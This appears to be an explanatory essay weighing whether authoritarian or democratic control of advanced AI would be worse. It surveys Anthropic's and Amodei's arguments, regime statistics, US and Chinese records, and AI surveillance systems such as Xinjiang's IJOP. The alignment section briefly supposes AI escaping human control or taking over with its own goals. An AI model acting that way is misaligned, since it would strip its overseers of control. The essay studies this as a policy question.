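# Would authoritarian control of advanced AI be worse than democratic control?

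## What exactly is being compared?

Advanced AI could give those who control it great power over everyone else, and much of the debate about AI policy concerns which countries should hold that power. Officials, companies and writers who want democracies to stay ahead usually assume the comparative premise, that the world would go much worse if an authoritarian state controlled the most advanced AI than if a democratic one did. An "AI winner" is a state, company or group whose control of AI lets it shape the world's future far more than anyone else can. Most writers who discuss an authoritarian AI winner have in mind the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China.

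The comparative premise can be true even if racing to build advanced AI is a mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country gains by hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking. They argue this even though, for much of the paper, they grant that a country's security depends on who builds AGI first. They also note that a moral case for racing, if it counted everyone's interests and not only one nation's, would require the preferred side's victory to be much better for the world, which is the comparative premise.

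### How its proponents state it

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, set out its case in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two scenarios for the year in its title. In the hopeful one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese labs from copying the abilities of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months. The Chinese state puts them to use faster, sells cheap AI to much of the world and has hacked into critical infrastructure in most countries.

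Anthropic cares which scenario comes true mainly because authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and AI may remove that need. It also says that AI will shift the military balance, and that a close race would tempt companies and governments on both sides to neglect safety. The announcement of the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself China is still slightly behind. So Anthropic is comparing a comfortable democratic lead with a near tie. The paper has no scenario in which China dominates the world, and Anthropic expects the contest to continue with no definite end.

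In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane their soldiers and police are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He fears four tools most: armies of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advice on strategy. If only one country had such AI, it could also overpower the others, and the two dangers together could produce a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He ranks the CCP as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with competitive AI, then all other autocracies, and finally AI companies. By September 2026 he wanted AI progress to slow down, but he still warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian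 powers.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's long 2024 essay on AI's next decade, *Situational Awareness*, made an earlier version of the argument and did much to shape the debate. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner complete military dominance. A dictator could use it to conquer other countries and to replace soldiers and police at home with machines that never rebel. Aschenbrenner defends democracy on the unusual ground that nobody knows what the right values are, so power should stay with systems that can experiment and correct their errors. The defence does not rest on the thought that "our values are better". Aschenbrenner concedes that a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone, but thinks the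 history of dictators makes that a bad bet.

### Which democracies and which autocracies?

In a democracy, voters can remove their rulers in free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts, rights and a legislature that limit the rulers between elections. In an authoritarian regime, or autocracy, voters cannot remove the rulers through elections. These definitions do not imply that autocracies treat people worse. Some autocracies are mild, and a government can win fair elections and still treat people abominably, so the claim needs evidence about how regimes behave.

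The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to sort the world's regimes into four categories. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the classifications as of the end of 2025.

| Category | Defining features | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
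| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% | Russia, India, Singapore |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom |
| Liberal democracy | Also courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |

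Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who published the scheme in 2018, found that it disagreed with other datasets in 7 to 12 per cent of cases, counting each country in each year as one case. It was more likely than those datasets to class regimes with manipulated elections as autocracies. These doubts do not change which side of the line the two leading AI powers fall on, but they make it uncertain whether the United States is a liberal democracy. It lost that classification in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, though Nord and colleagues mark it as a borderline case that might still qualify. An argument for the premise that relies on the virtues of liberal democracy assumes that the likely winner is one, and that assumption needs checking.

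V-Dem has no separate category for totalitarianism, an extreme form of autocracy that tries to control all of social and private life through ideology, surveillance and violence. Today's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and a one-person AI dictatorship would therefore all count as closed autocracies, although each makes for a very different comparison with democracy. China has a ruling party, a high-tech surveillance state and a vast number of human officials. Even Amodei, who fears the CCP most, describes AI surveillance on a scale that does not exist there today. Stalin's regime was totalitarian and killed on an enormous scale, but it depended on policemen, informers and party officials, and his rule ended when he died. A dictator whose army and police were machines would depend on far fewer people than either regime, and no such dictator has existed.

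Evidence about one of these cases is therefore weak evidence about the others. The premise will seem obvious to a reader who pictures Stalin but may puzzle one who pictures Singapore. An AI dictatorship could also begin in a democracy through capture, when a leader, faction or company that voters cannot remove seizes the country's AI and uses it to gain lasting power.

### Alignment, decisive strategic advantage and lock-in

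Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. An aligned system controlled by a dictator does what the dictator wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk, alongside a takeover by AI with its own goals. The values of whoever controls the AI matter most when alignment succeeds. If the AI escapes human control, it won't follow the wishes of the Politburo or Congress, and regime type matters only to the extent that it made that failure more or less likely.

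A little algebra keeps the two effects apart. Let V<sub>D</sub> and V<sub>A</sub> stand for how good the future is under a democratic and an authoritarian winner that keeps control of its AI, and U for how good it is if control fails, whoever built the system. Let p<sub>D</sub> and p<sub>A</sub> be each winner's chance of keeping control. The expected advantage of a democratic winner is then:

p<sub>D</sub> × (V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>A</sub>) + (p<sub>D</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>) × (V<sub>A</sub> − U)

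The part before the plus sign measures the difference in values, and the part after it measures the difference in safety. If both regimes have a 50% chance of keeping control, the safety part is zero and a gap of 40 points between the two futures adds only 20 to the total. If the autocracy would build AI more carefully, and life under it is better than a world that has lost control of AI, the safety part counts against the democracy and could cancel its advantage in values. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should therefore care less about the winner's values and more about which regime would build AI safely.

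A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the idea with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, a lead of one to three years might give as large an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two further conditions. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the new weapons would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. Amodei is unsure whether AI could defeat deterrence, for instance by finding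 nuclear submarines, but does not want to rely on the hope that it could not.

Lock-in means that some values or institutions will very probably persist for an extremely long time. Past dictatorships all faced coups, revolts or the ruler's death, and some people fear that AI could remove most of these threats. A regime might become permanent within its own borders while rivals flourish outside them, so lock-in does not require world domination. It could also happen under a democracy. Aschenbrenner expects anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a terrible temptation to crush opposition and lock in a grand plan for humanity, and hopes that American institutions would resist it. Lock-in makes the premise much more important, because a bad regime that lasts a million years does vastly more harm than one that lasts forty.

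### How much control?

"Controlling the most advanced AI" can mean using it at home, holding a lead over several rival powers, or dominating the world, and arguments for the premise often shift between these meanings. Bauschard (2026) raises this objection to Amodei in *The Race to What?*. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading" means, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in one model turns into military domination.

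An autocracy that uses AI only within its own borders mostly harms its own people. Amodei accepts that the Chinese are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is a strange reason to build American weapons, because a government does not threaten other countries just because it is authoritarian. The proponents answer that the harm spreads. Anthropic cites Chinese hacking abroad and the sale of surveillance technology to other autocrats.

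A democratic lead may also do little for people inside China. The CCP could run a police state on AI that is a year or two out of date. Aschenbrenner would even offer China a guarantee of non-interference once America had clearly won, which would leave the CCP in power. Amodei, by contrast, hopes for a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. So even if domestic repression would be as terrible as the proponents fear, it is only a weak argument for a democratic lead unless the lead would prevent it.

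A country that leads in AI among several powers sells its systems abroad, sets technical and legal norms and can put military pressure on its neighbours, but other countries keep their own governments and can try to catch up. Anthropic's scenarios describe this situation. Here the premise is about degrees of influence, and the claim of "much worse" needs more argument than it would for a world dictatorship. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing a race is much less terrible if the losers can together hold off the winner. Amodei replies that a balance of power protects states but not their citizens, because several AI-armed autocracies could each repress their own populations, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

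If one side dominates the world, no rivals can restrain it and nobody can flee. Its values matter more in this scenario than in any other. This is the most alarming version of the premise, and it also depends on the most assumptions, since AI must both obey its controllers and give them a decisive strategic advantage.

### Worse on average, worse at worst, or wrong in itself?

"Worse" also has several meanings. It can mean that authoritarian control would have worse results on average, across all the ways it might go. Anthropic roughly claims this when it calls a good transition "less likely" under regimes that treat AI as a tool of repression. The comparison depends on ordinary autocracies as well as brutal ones, and on how ordinary democracies would behave with the same power.

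Amodei's global dictatorship belongs to a different argument, about worst cases. If authoritarian control led to the same future as democratic control nine times in ten, and to permanent tyranny the tenth time, its average outcome could still be far worse if the tyranny were bad enough. But a captured democracy might end in the same tyranny, so defenders of this argument have to show that an authoritarian winner is more likely to produce it, or would produce something worse.

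Others hold that authoritarian control is wrong in itself, whatever it does for people's welfare. Anthropic's statement that responsibility for AI's rules should rest with elected governments can be read this way, and so can Amodei's complaint that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does. On this view, even a kind and competent autocrat wrongs the people who never agreed to be ruled, so the objection doesn't depend on an autocracy's record of economic growth or atrocities. But it shows that the world would go *much* worse under authoritarian control only if political voice carries great moral weight. It also raises a problem for a democracy that dominates the world. An elected American government that ruled the planet would answer to American voters, but nearly everyone else would be unable to remove it.

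### Whose control is "democratic"?

Democratic control of advanced AI could mean control by an elected government, an alliance of democracies, or a private company based in a democracy. Voters can dismiss an elected government. Anthropic credits the lead in chips to democracies including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but an alliance of these countries would have no common electorate that could vote out its leadership. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, a small number of labs, all in the United States, hold the most capable models, and voters do not choose the labs' executives.

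Putting an elected government in charge of advanced AI does not guarantee that control stays democratic either. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to let a state dominate its rivals would give the few people running it similar power over their own country, probably more than democratic checks could withstand. A country that entered the contest as a democracy could therefore stop being one.

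## How have democracies and autocracies treated people so far?

On most outcomes researchers have compared across countries, democracies have treated their own citizens better than autocracies have. The difference is very large for mass killing and much smaller for income and health. Democracies have treated people who could not vote in their elections considerably worse than those who could. Whichever kind of government won the race for advanced AI would hold power mostly over people who could not vote in its elections.

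### Killing and famine

In *20th Century Democide*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*, the American political scientist Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987, over four times as many as died in battle. He called such killing "democide" and included deaths from massacre, forced labour and deliberate starvation. He attributed about 1% of the deaths to democracies. Nearly all of their victims were foreigners killed in wartime, mainly civilians in the German and Japanese cities that Britain and America bombed.

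A few autocracies did most of the killing. Communist regimes in the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Vietnam and Yugoslavia, together with Nazi Germany, account for about 128 million deaths, or three-quarters of the total. Rummel counted 432 state regimes in the period and found estimates of democide for only 141. The average death toll for autocracies is therefore high largely because of a handful of totalitarian regimes.

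These figures are rough. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić, 2004) compared Rummel's numbers for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, because many came from hearsay and heavily biased writers. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff agrees that Rummel usually picked numbers near the highest guesses, but she defends looking for patterns in imprecise data. The ranking of regimes would still be hard to overturn, because Rummel's lowest total for authoritarian regimes is above his highest for democracies, and his lowest for totalitarian regimes is above his highest for authoritarian ones.

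The 1% share is much less certain. In a later note on his website, also titled *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine and 50 million deaths in colonies, raising his world total to 262 million. If democracies were responsible for half of the added colonial deaths, their share would rise from 1% to about 10%.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related claim about famine, that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major one. *Democide and Democracy* (Spencer, 2005) shortens this to the claim that famines never occur in democracies, which is too strong, because hunger killed many people under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen argues that a government can usually prevent famine quite cheaply if it wants to, and that journalists and opposition parties warn it of the danger and give it a reason to act. India has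 had no famine on the scale of 1943 since it became independent. In China, the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside rapidly, led to a famine that killed around 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on the inflated figures, and no newspaper or opposition party could object.

Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze also compared ordinary death rates in India and China in the 1980s. India's rate was so much higher that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China had suffered in the whole famine. Elections and newspapers helped to prevent sudden mass starvation but did much less to reduce chronic hunger and untreated disease.

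### Repression, income and health

Torture, political imprisonment and killings by the police are far more common than mass murder, so researchers can study them in more detail. *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Davenport and Armstrong, 2004) analysed the years 1976 to 1996 without assuming a straight-line relationship between democracy and human rights violations. It found that more democracy made no difference below a certain level, but above that level violations fell roughly in proportion as democracy increased. *Violence Breeds Violence* (Rivera Celestino, 2012) puts the threshold at 8 on the Polity scale, a common measure of democracy with a maximum score of 10. *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) reports that a second research team reached a similar conclusion.

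So elections alone were not enough to protect people from their government. This evidence favours an American AI winner only if the United States stays well above the minimum standard for a democracy, which is less certain now that V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, a study of 137 countries, found that democracy generally reduced repression, but the process of becoming a democracy tended to increase it.

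Fear also weakens the protection that democracy gives people. Rivera Celestino reviews several studies in which democracies facing violent rebellion lost most of their advantage over autocracies. In his own data on 49 democracies, governments abused people more where murder rates were higher. This may be partly because frightened voters want harsh policies. A country that believed it was in a race for control of the world would probably have many frightened voters.

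*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has a GDP per head 20 to 25% higher than it would otherwise have had. The paper covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and identifies 122 transitions to democracy. Countries tend to become democracies just after a slump, which makes new democracies look poor, so the paper accounts for this in three ways. It models each country's earlier path of income, compares new democracies with dictatorships that had similar recent histories, and uses regional waves of democratisation to pick out changes that did not come from a country's own economy. The three methods gave fairly similar results.

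A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year, which is worthwhile but small compared with the difference between good and bad economic policy. The real gap may be larger, because dictators exaggerate their countries' growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

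The evidence on health also favors democracy. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became and stayed democratic with artificial comparison countries. Each comparison country was a weighted average of 55 lasting autocracies, matched to the new democracy on income, schooling, child mortality and other factors. After ten years, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effects of HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies, or about 20 extra months for someone who could expect another 55 years. In a separate analysis, the link between democracy and deaths from injuries and chronic disease disappeared when the researchers removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy. Autocracies can do very well on other aspects of health, especially with foreign money. Ethiopia,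 Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016, and all four received large amounts of aid.

An autocracy's performance depends heavily on who runs it, which averages can hide. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Growth often rose or fell sharply after autocrats died, but there was no detectable effect after democratic leaders died. In autocracies, a ruler one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards.

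This result is weaker than it looks. Only 22 of the dead leaders were democrats, so the data could easily have missed an effect. Autocracies with political parties also showed no effect as a group, although Mao had a party and still did great damage. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025) used a different method to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth, and found that autocrats were not much more likely than democrats to stand out as good or bad. The common belief that results under autocracy depend heavily on who rules therefore has only mixed support for economic growth. It has much stronger support for mass killing, since a few dictators were responsible for most of it.

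### Why do some rulers provide public goods?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explained these differences without assuming that elected leaders are kinder. In their theory, every ruler wants to stay in office and needs enough supporters, called the winning coalition, to do so. Rulers draw these supporters from a larger group called the selectorate, which gives the theory its name. They can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which benefit only the recipients.

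Suppose a country has a million people and its ruler has $100 million to spend. A water system would use up the money and be worth $500 to each person, or five times its cost in total. A dictator who depends on 1,000 generals and officials could instead give each of them $100,000, which they would much prefer to clean water. An equally selfish elected leader who needs 500,000 voters could give each of them only $200, so the water system is the better way to win their support. Payments are worth more to each supporter than the water system only when the ruler needs fewer than 200,000 supporters.

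The theory also explains why a dictator's supporters stay loyal. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from 500,000 people, a general who backs a rival has little assurance of keeping his place once the rival takes power. The dictator can therefore pay supporters less and keep more of the money. In a democracy, a voter who switches sides has a good chance of being in the next majority and risks little.

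Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that countries with larger coalitions were better governed by many measures. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in 2008 that the statistical procedure had in effect left out democracy itself, and that many of the results no longer held when they included it. So coalition size may not be what matters most. Countries with large coalitions also tend to have courts, newspapers and habits of compromise, and cross-country data can't easily separate the effects of these from the effect of coalition size.

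Even if the theory is right, it gives no reason to expect elected leaders to treat foreigners well. Suppose the water system poisons a river in the country next door and costs each of ten million people there $1,000. The total harm is $10 billion, twenty times the benefit, but none of the victims belongs to the elected leader's coalition. Unless voters care about their neighbours, or the neighbours can retaliate, the leader still gains by building the water system.

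### People without a vote

Democracies have often mistreated people who had no vote. By 1860 most white men in the United States could vote, but Americans held nearly four million people in slavery, about one in eight of the population. Tsar Alexander II, an absolute monarch, freed Russia's serfs in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery. Britain and France extended the vote at home while ruling large empires whose subjects had little or no say in their government. Rummel lists massacres of Filipinos during the American conquest, deaths in British concentration camps in South Africa and French killings in Algeria.

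The Bengal famine of 1943 shows how much Sen's argument depends on who can vote. Britain was a democracy with a lively press, yet around three million people died in a province it ruled. Bengal had an elected ministry with limited powers, but London controlled the shipping that could have brought in more grain, and nobody in Bengal could vote for the House of Commons. British officials had removed rice and boats from coastal areas so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them, and the war cabinet repeatedly refused to send as much food as officials in India requested. Historians disagree about how much crop failure, wartime inflation and British policy each contributed to the famine.

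Democracies have also removed other countries' governments, including elected ones. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953, and the CIA did the same to Guatemala's elected president a year later. The Soviet Union was at least as forceful, sending tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

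Democracies do not seem to spare enemy civilians in war. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that regime type explained how many civilians a state deliberately killed. The number depended on whether killing civilians looked militarily useful. Alexander Downes found that democracies were, if anything, more likely to target civilians in long wars of attrition, perhaps because elected leaders wanted to end the war before more of their own soldiers died. Consistent with this explanation, Valentino and his co-authors found in later work that highly democratic states lose fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in war.

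Rummel argues that such killing supports his theory, because democratic governments did it in secret. Britain's government, for example, told Parliament that its bombers were attacking military targets. His argument has some merit, but it implies that democracy protects foreigners only when voters find out what their government is doing and object. In his statistical tests, a regime's power over its society predicted the killing of its own people much better than the killing of foreigners. Even so, no democracy in the past century has done anything comparable to Nazi Germany, most of whose victims were not German.

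The strongest evidence in favour of democratic control comes from the years after 1945. The United States had close to absolute power over defeated Japan and its zone of Germany, whose people could not vote in American elections, and both places became prosperous democracies. The Soviet Union imposed dictatorships in its part of Europe. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use it to conquer anyone. This is probably the closest history has come to testing whether democracies treat people under their power better than autocracies do, and the democracy did much better. But the United States had selfish reasons to be generous, because it needed allies against the Soviet Union. A country with a decisive strategic advantage from AI would not have the same reasons.

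Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States won the AI race, nearly everyone affected would be unable to vote in its elections. Suppose Americans would be 30 points better off on some welfare scale if their own country won than if an autocracy did, and everyone else 5 points better off. The average gain would be 6 points, of which 4.8 would come from the treatment of non-Americans. If everyone else were no better off, the average gain would fall to 1.2 points. The best-documented part of the case for democracy is how democracies treat their own citizens, which directly concerns very few of the people at stake. An alliance of all the world's democracies would do better, even without a common electorate, because about a quarter of humanity lives in a democracy.

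### Authoritarian or aggressive?

Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the magazine *Current Affairs*, objects that Amodei should ask whether a state is aggressive abroad, not whether it is authoritarian at home.

The recent record of the two leading AI powers fits this objection fairly well. China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, partly to punish it for overthrowing the murderous Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and withdrew after a month of fighting that killed tens of thousands of people. China has not fought a full-scale war since. But it skirmished with Vietnam through the 1980s, killed 64 Vietnamese sailors at a disputed reef in 1988, and fought Indian troops hand to hand in 2020, in a clash that killed at least 24 soldiers. Its coastguard rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them, and its forces rehearse a blockade of Taiwan.

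In the same period the United States invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and bombed Serbia, Libya and several other countries. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that violence by all sides in the main war zones after 2001 directly killed about 940,000 people. Some American wars had good justifications, such as the 1991 Gulf War, which the United Nations authorised and which reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. But judged only by its use of force abroad since 1979, the United States looks more aggressive than China.

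The usual reply is that China has been restrained because it was weak. It was poor for most of this period and opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, only in 2017. Where it can get its way, as in Hong Kong and much of the South China Sea, it has become more forceful as it has grown stronger. This reply has some weight, but it also makes the American record a more worrying guide to the future. The United States fought many of its wars in the two decades after the Soviet collapse, when no rival could stop it. If a state's conduct when it is powerful shows what it is like, we know more about America than about China. To its credit, America did not annex the countries it defeated, but it did invade Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

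China has also often shown restraint over territory. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that since 1949 it had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often accepting less than half of the disputed land. Autocracies also differ from one another. Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships run by a civilian party start military conflicts about as often as democracies do, while those run by one strongman start many more. China was fairly clearly a civilian-party dictatorship until Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and gathered power around himself.

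Robinson's distinction therefore suits a world of several powers, but it matters less if one state dominates everyone. Such a state would have no foreign rivals left to attack, so the concern would be how it treats people who are under its control and cannot resist. The closest evidence is how the CCP has treated people inside China and how the United States has treated people in places such as the Philippines and occupied Japan.

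### China's record at home

The World Bank credits China with lifting close to 800 million people out of extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978, about three-quarters of the global reduction in that time. Few governments, democratic or autocratic, have done as much good for as many people. China was poorer than India in the 1970s and is now several times richer. It has also eliminated malaria, which India has not.

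It is harder to say how much credit the CCP deserves. Part of the growth came from ending the party's own disastrous policies, and China started out so poor partly because Mao had kept it poor. Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast under dictatorships, then more slowly but still impressively as democracies. But ending bad policies does not by itself produce thirty years of rapid growth. Russia dismantled its planned economy in the 1990s and fell into a long depression. China's leaders tested reforms in a few places, kept the ones that worked, and built roads, ports and schools on a vast scale.

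The same party has also done terrible things since Mao's death. Under the one-child policy, which began around 1980 and ended in 2015, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. In 1983 alone, doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations. The policy achieved less than its defenders think, because the birth rate had already fallen from about six children per woman to under three during the 1970s, under earlier rules that were also coercive. In Xinjiang, from 2017 on, the state detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps and used mass surveillance to decide whom to detain. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China may have committed crimes against humanity there.

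Population control in India and China offers a partial comparison. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents, and her government then sterilised some eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them by force. The campaign ended after she held an election and lost it badly, whereas China's one-child policy lasted for 35 years.

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) carried out both the Great Leap Forward and, within a generation, Deng Xiaoping's reforms. People who expect a CCP victory to resemble the years before 1978 and people who expect it to resemble the years after are both relying on real history. The later years are a better guide because they are more recent, but they also include the repression in Xinjiang.

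### From the average country to one AI winner

The records of the United States and China should count for more than averages across many countries, because the country that wins the AI race would most likely be one of these two, and we already know a lot about both. A study of 175 countries can show what usually happens when a country becomes democratic. But China has grown much faster than the average autocracy, and the United States has used force abroad much more than the average democracy.

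Some of the averages also measure things that advanced AI could make unimportant. If AI made the world ten times richer, the 20% gain that Acemoglu and colleagues found would matter far less than who shared in the wealth. The evidence on killing and repression is more relevant, because greater wealth would not protect people from a government that wants to harm them.

All of these figures come from a time when rulers depended on other people and had rivals abroad. Those limits helped end the worst regimes. The Allies defeated Nazi Germany, and a Vietnamese army drove out the Khmer Rouge after less than four years. Mao's famine ended after other party leaders pressed for a retreat from his policies. No outside enemy could stop a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, so twentieth-century death tolls may understate what the worst autocratic winner could do.

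Removing those limits would make a democratic winner more dangerous too, at least to foreigners. Colonial peoples won independence partly because rebellion and two world wars had made empires too expensive to keep. Voters often objected to colonial wars because their sons were dying, and they would not have that reason to object to a war fought by machines. The historical record is good evidence that a democracy that stays democratic is less likely than an autocracy to slaughter or starve its own citizens. There is much less evidence about how it would treat everyone else, mainly the encouraging example of American conduct after 1945 and the discouraging example of colonial rule.

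## How have both kinds of regime used surveillance and AI?

Governments of both kinds already use AI to watch people, often with similar tools and carelessness. The results have differed greatly in scale. China used software to help fill the camps in Xinjiang, and no democracy has used AI against its own citizens in a comparable way. But democracies have repeatedly abused surveillance, taken many years to stop, and protected foreigners much less than citizens.

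### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) followed six AI systems through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. They treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt. At each stage they looked for features that help a government coerce people, weaken accountability, keep safeguards that exist only for show, control information, repress people before they act, or single out groups for worse treatment.

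| System | Country | Purpose | Problems reported by Sania and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock licence-plate readers | United States | Tracking vehicles across a private company's camera network | Police log vague reasons for searches; informal sharing gets round state laws | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in crowds | No dedicated law; procedures vary between deployments | Expanding |
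| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Predicting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Scrapped by the city |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | 10% error rate; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China | Choosing people in Xinjiang to investigate and detain | Arbitrary signs of guilt; explicit targeting of Uyghurs | Expanding |
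| Sfera | Russia | Face-recognition payment on the Moscow metro | Led to the detention of 141 people over protests, as of 2022 | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues expected the harmful features to vary significantly between liberal democracies, autocracies and regimes in between, but found some in all six systems, in different combinations and with no clear pattern by regime. None of the six systems required very advanced AI. IJOP and Sfera lack oversight because few institutions can veto what the executive does with them. Flock's network lacks it because police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations all run their own cameras, so nobody is responsible for the whole network.

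Sania and colleagues were almost bound to find authoritarian features in each case, because they picked systems that fitted the categories of an earlier framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism. They relied on public sources in English, which reveal little about oversight in China, Russia or the Israeli army. They also did not measure scale or severity, so a welfare algorithm that a city abandoned counts the same as a system that sent people to camps. They left the study of features that might prevent abuse to future work, although a defender of democracy would point to those features.

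The paper's mapping also shows more of a pattern than its conclusion suggests. It lists information control and pre-emptive repression only for the Chinese and Russian systems, and safeguards that exist for show only for the American and Israeli ones. Six cases are too few to prove much either way, and the mapping may make the democracies look better than they are. The paper itself cites an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, into American police using Flock's cameras to follow protesters.

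Amsterdam's decision to drop SlimmeCheck is the clearest correction among the six. The city ran a series of bias audits, and officials pointed to test results showing that the algorithm did worse than the existing method. They had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents, many from immigrant families, of cheating on childcare benefits. That scandal brought down the national government in 2021. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police rewrote their policies, and British forces now use the technology far more than they did then.

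### How IJOP works in Xinjiang

IJOP is a police system that gathers data on the people of Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use and hired a Berlin security firm to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch could not access the central system, so outsiders have to rely on leaked files and procurement notices for what the app doesn't show.

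The authorities first collect data on everyone in the region. Cameras, some with facial recognition, record people in public. "Wifi sniffers" pick up the addresses that identify phones and computers, and checkpoints log who passes. The authorities have also taken DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Officials visit homes and enter details such as a person's height, car colour, bank account and use of any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The system links all of this to the person's national identity number.

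IJOP then flags people who depart from what it treats as normal. Much of this seems to work by simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the driver is to be investigated. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have stopped using a smartphone, seldom use their front door, use an abnormal amount of electricity, or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". People can also be flagged just for having a relative abroad.

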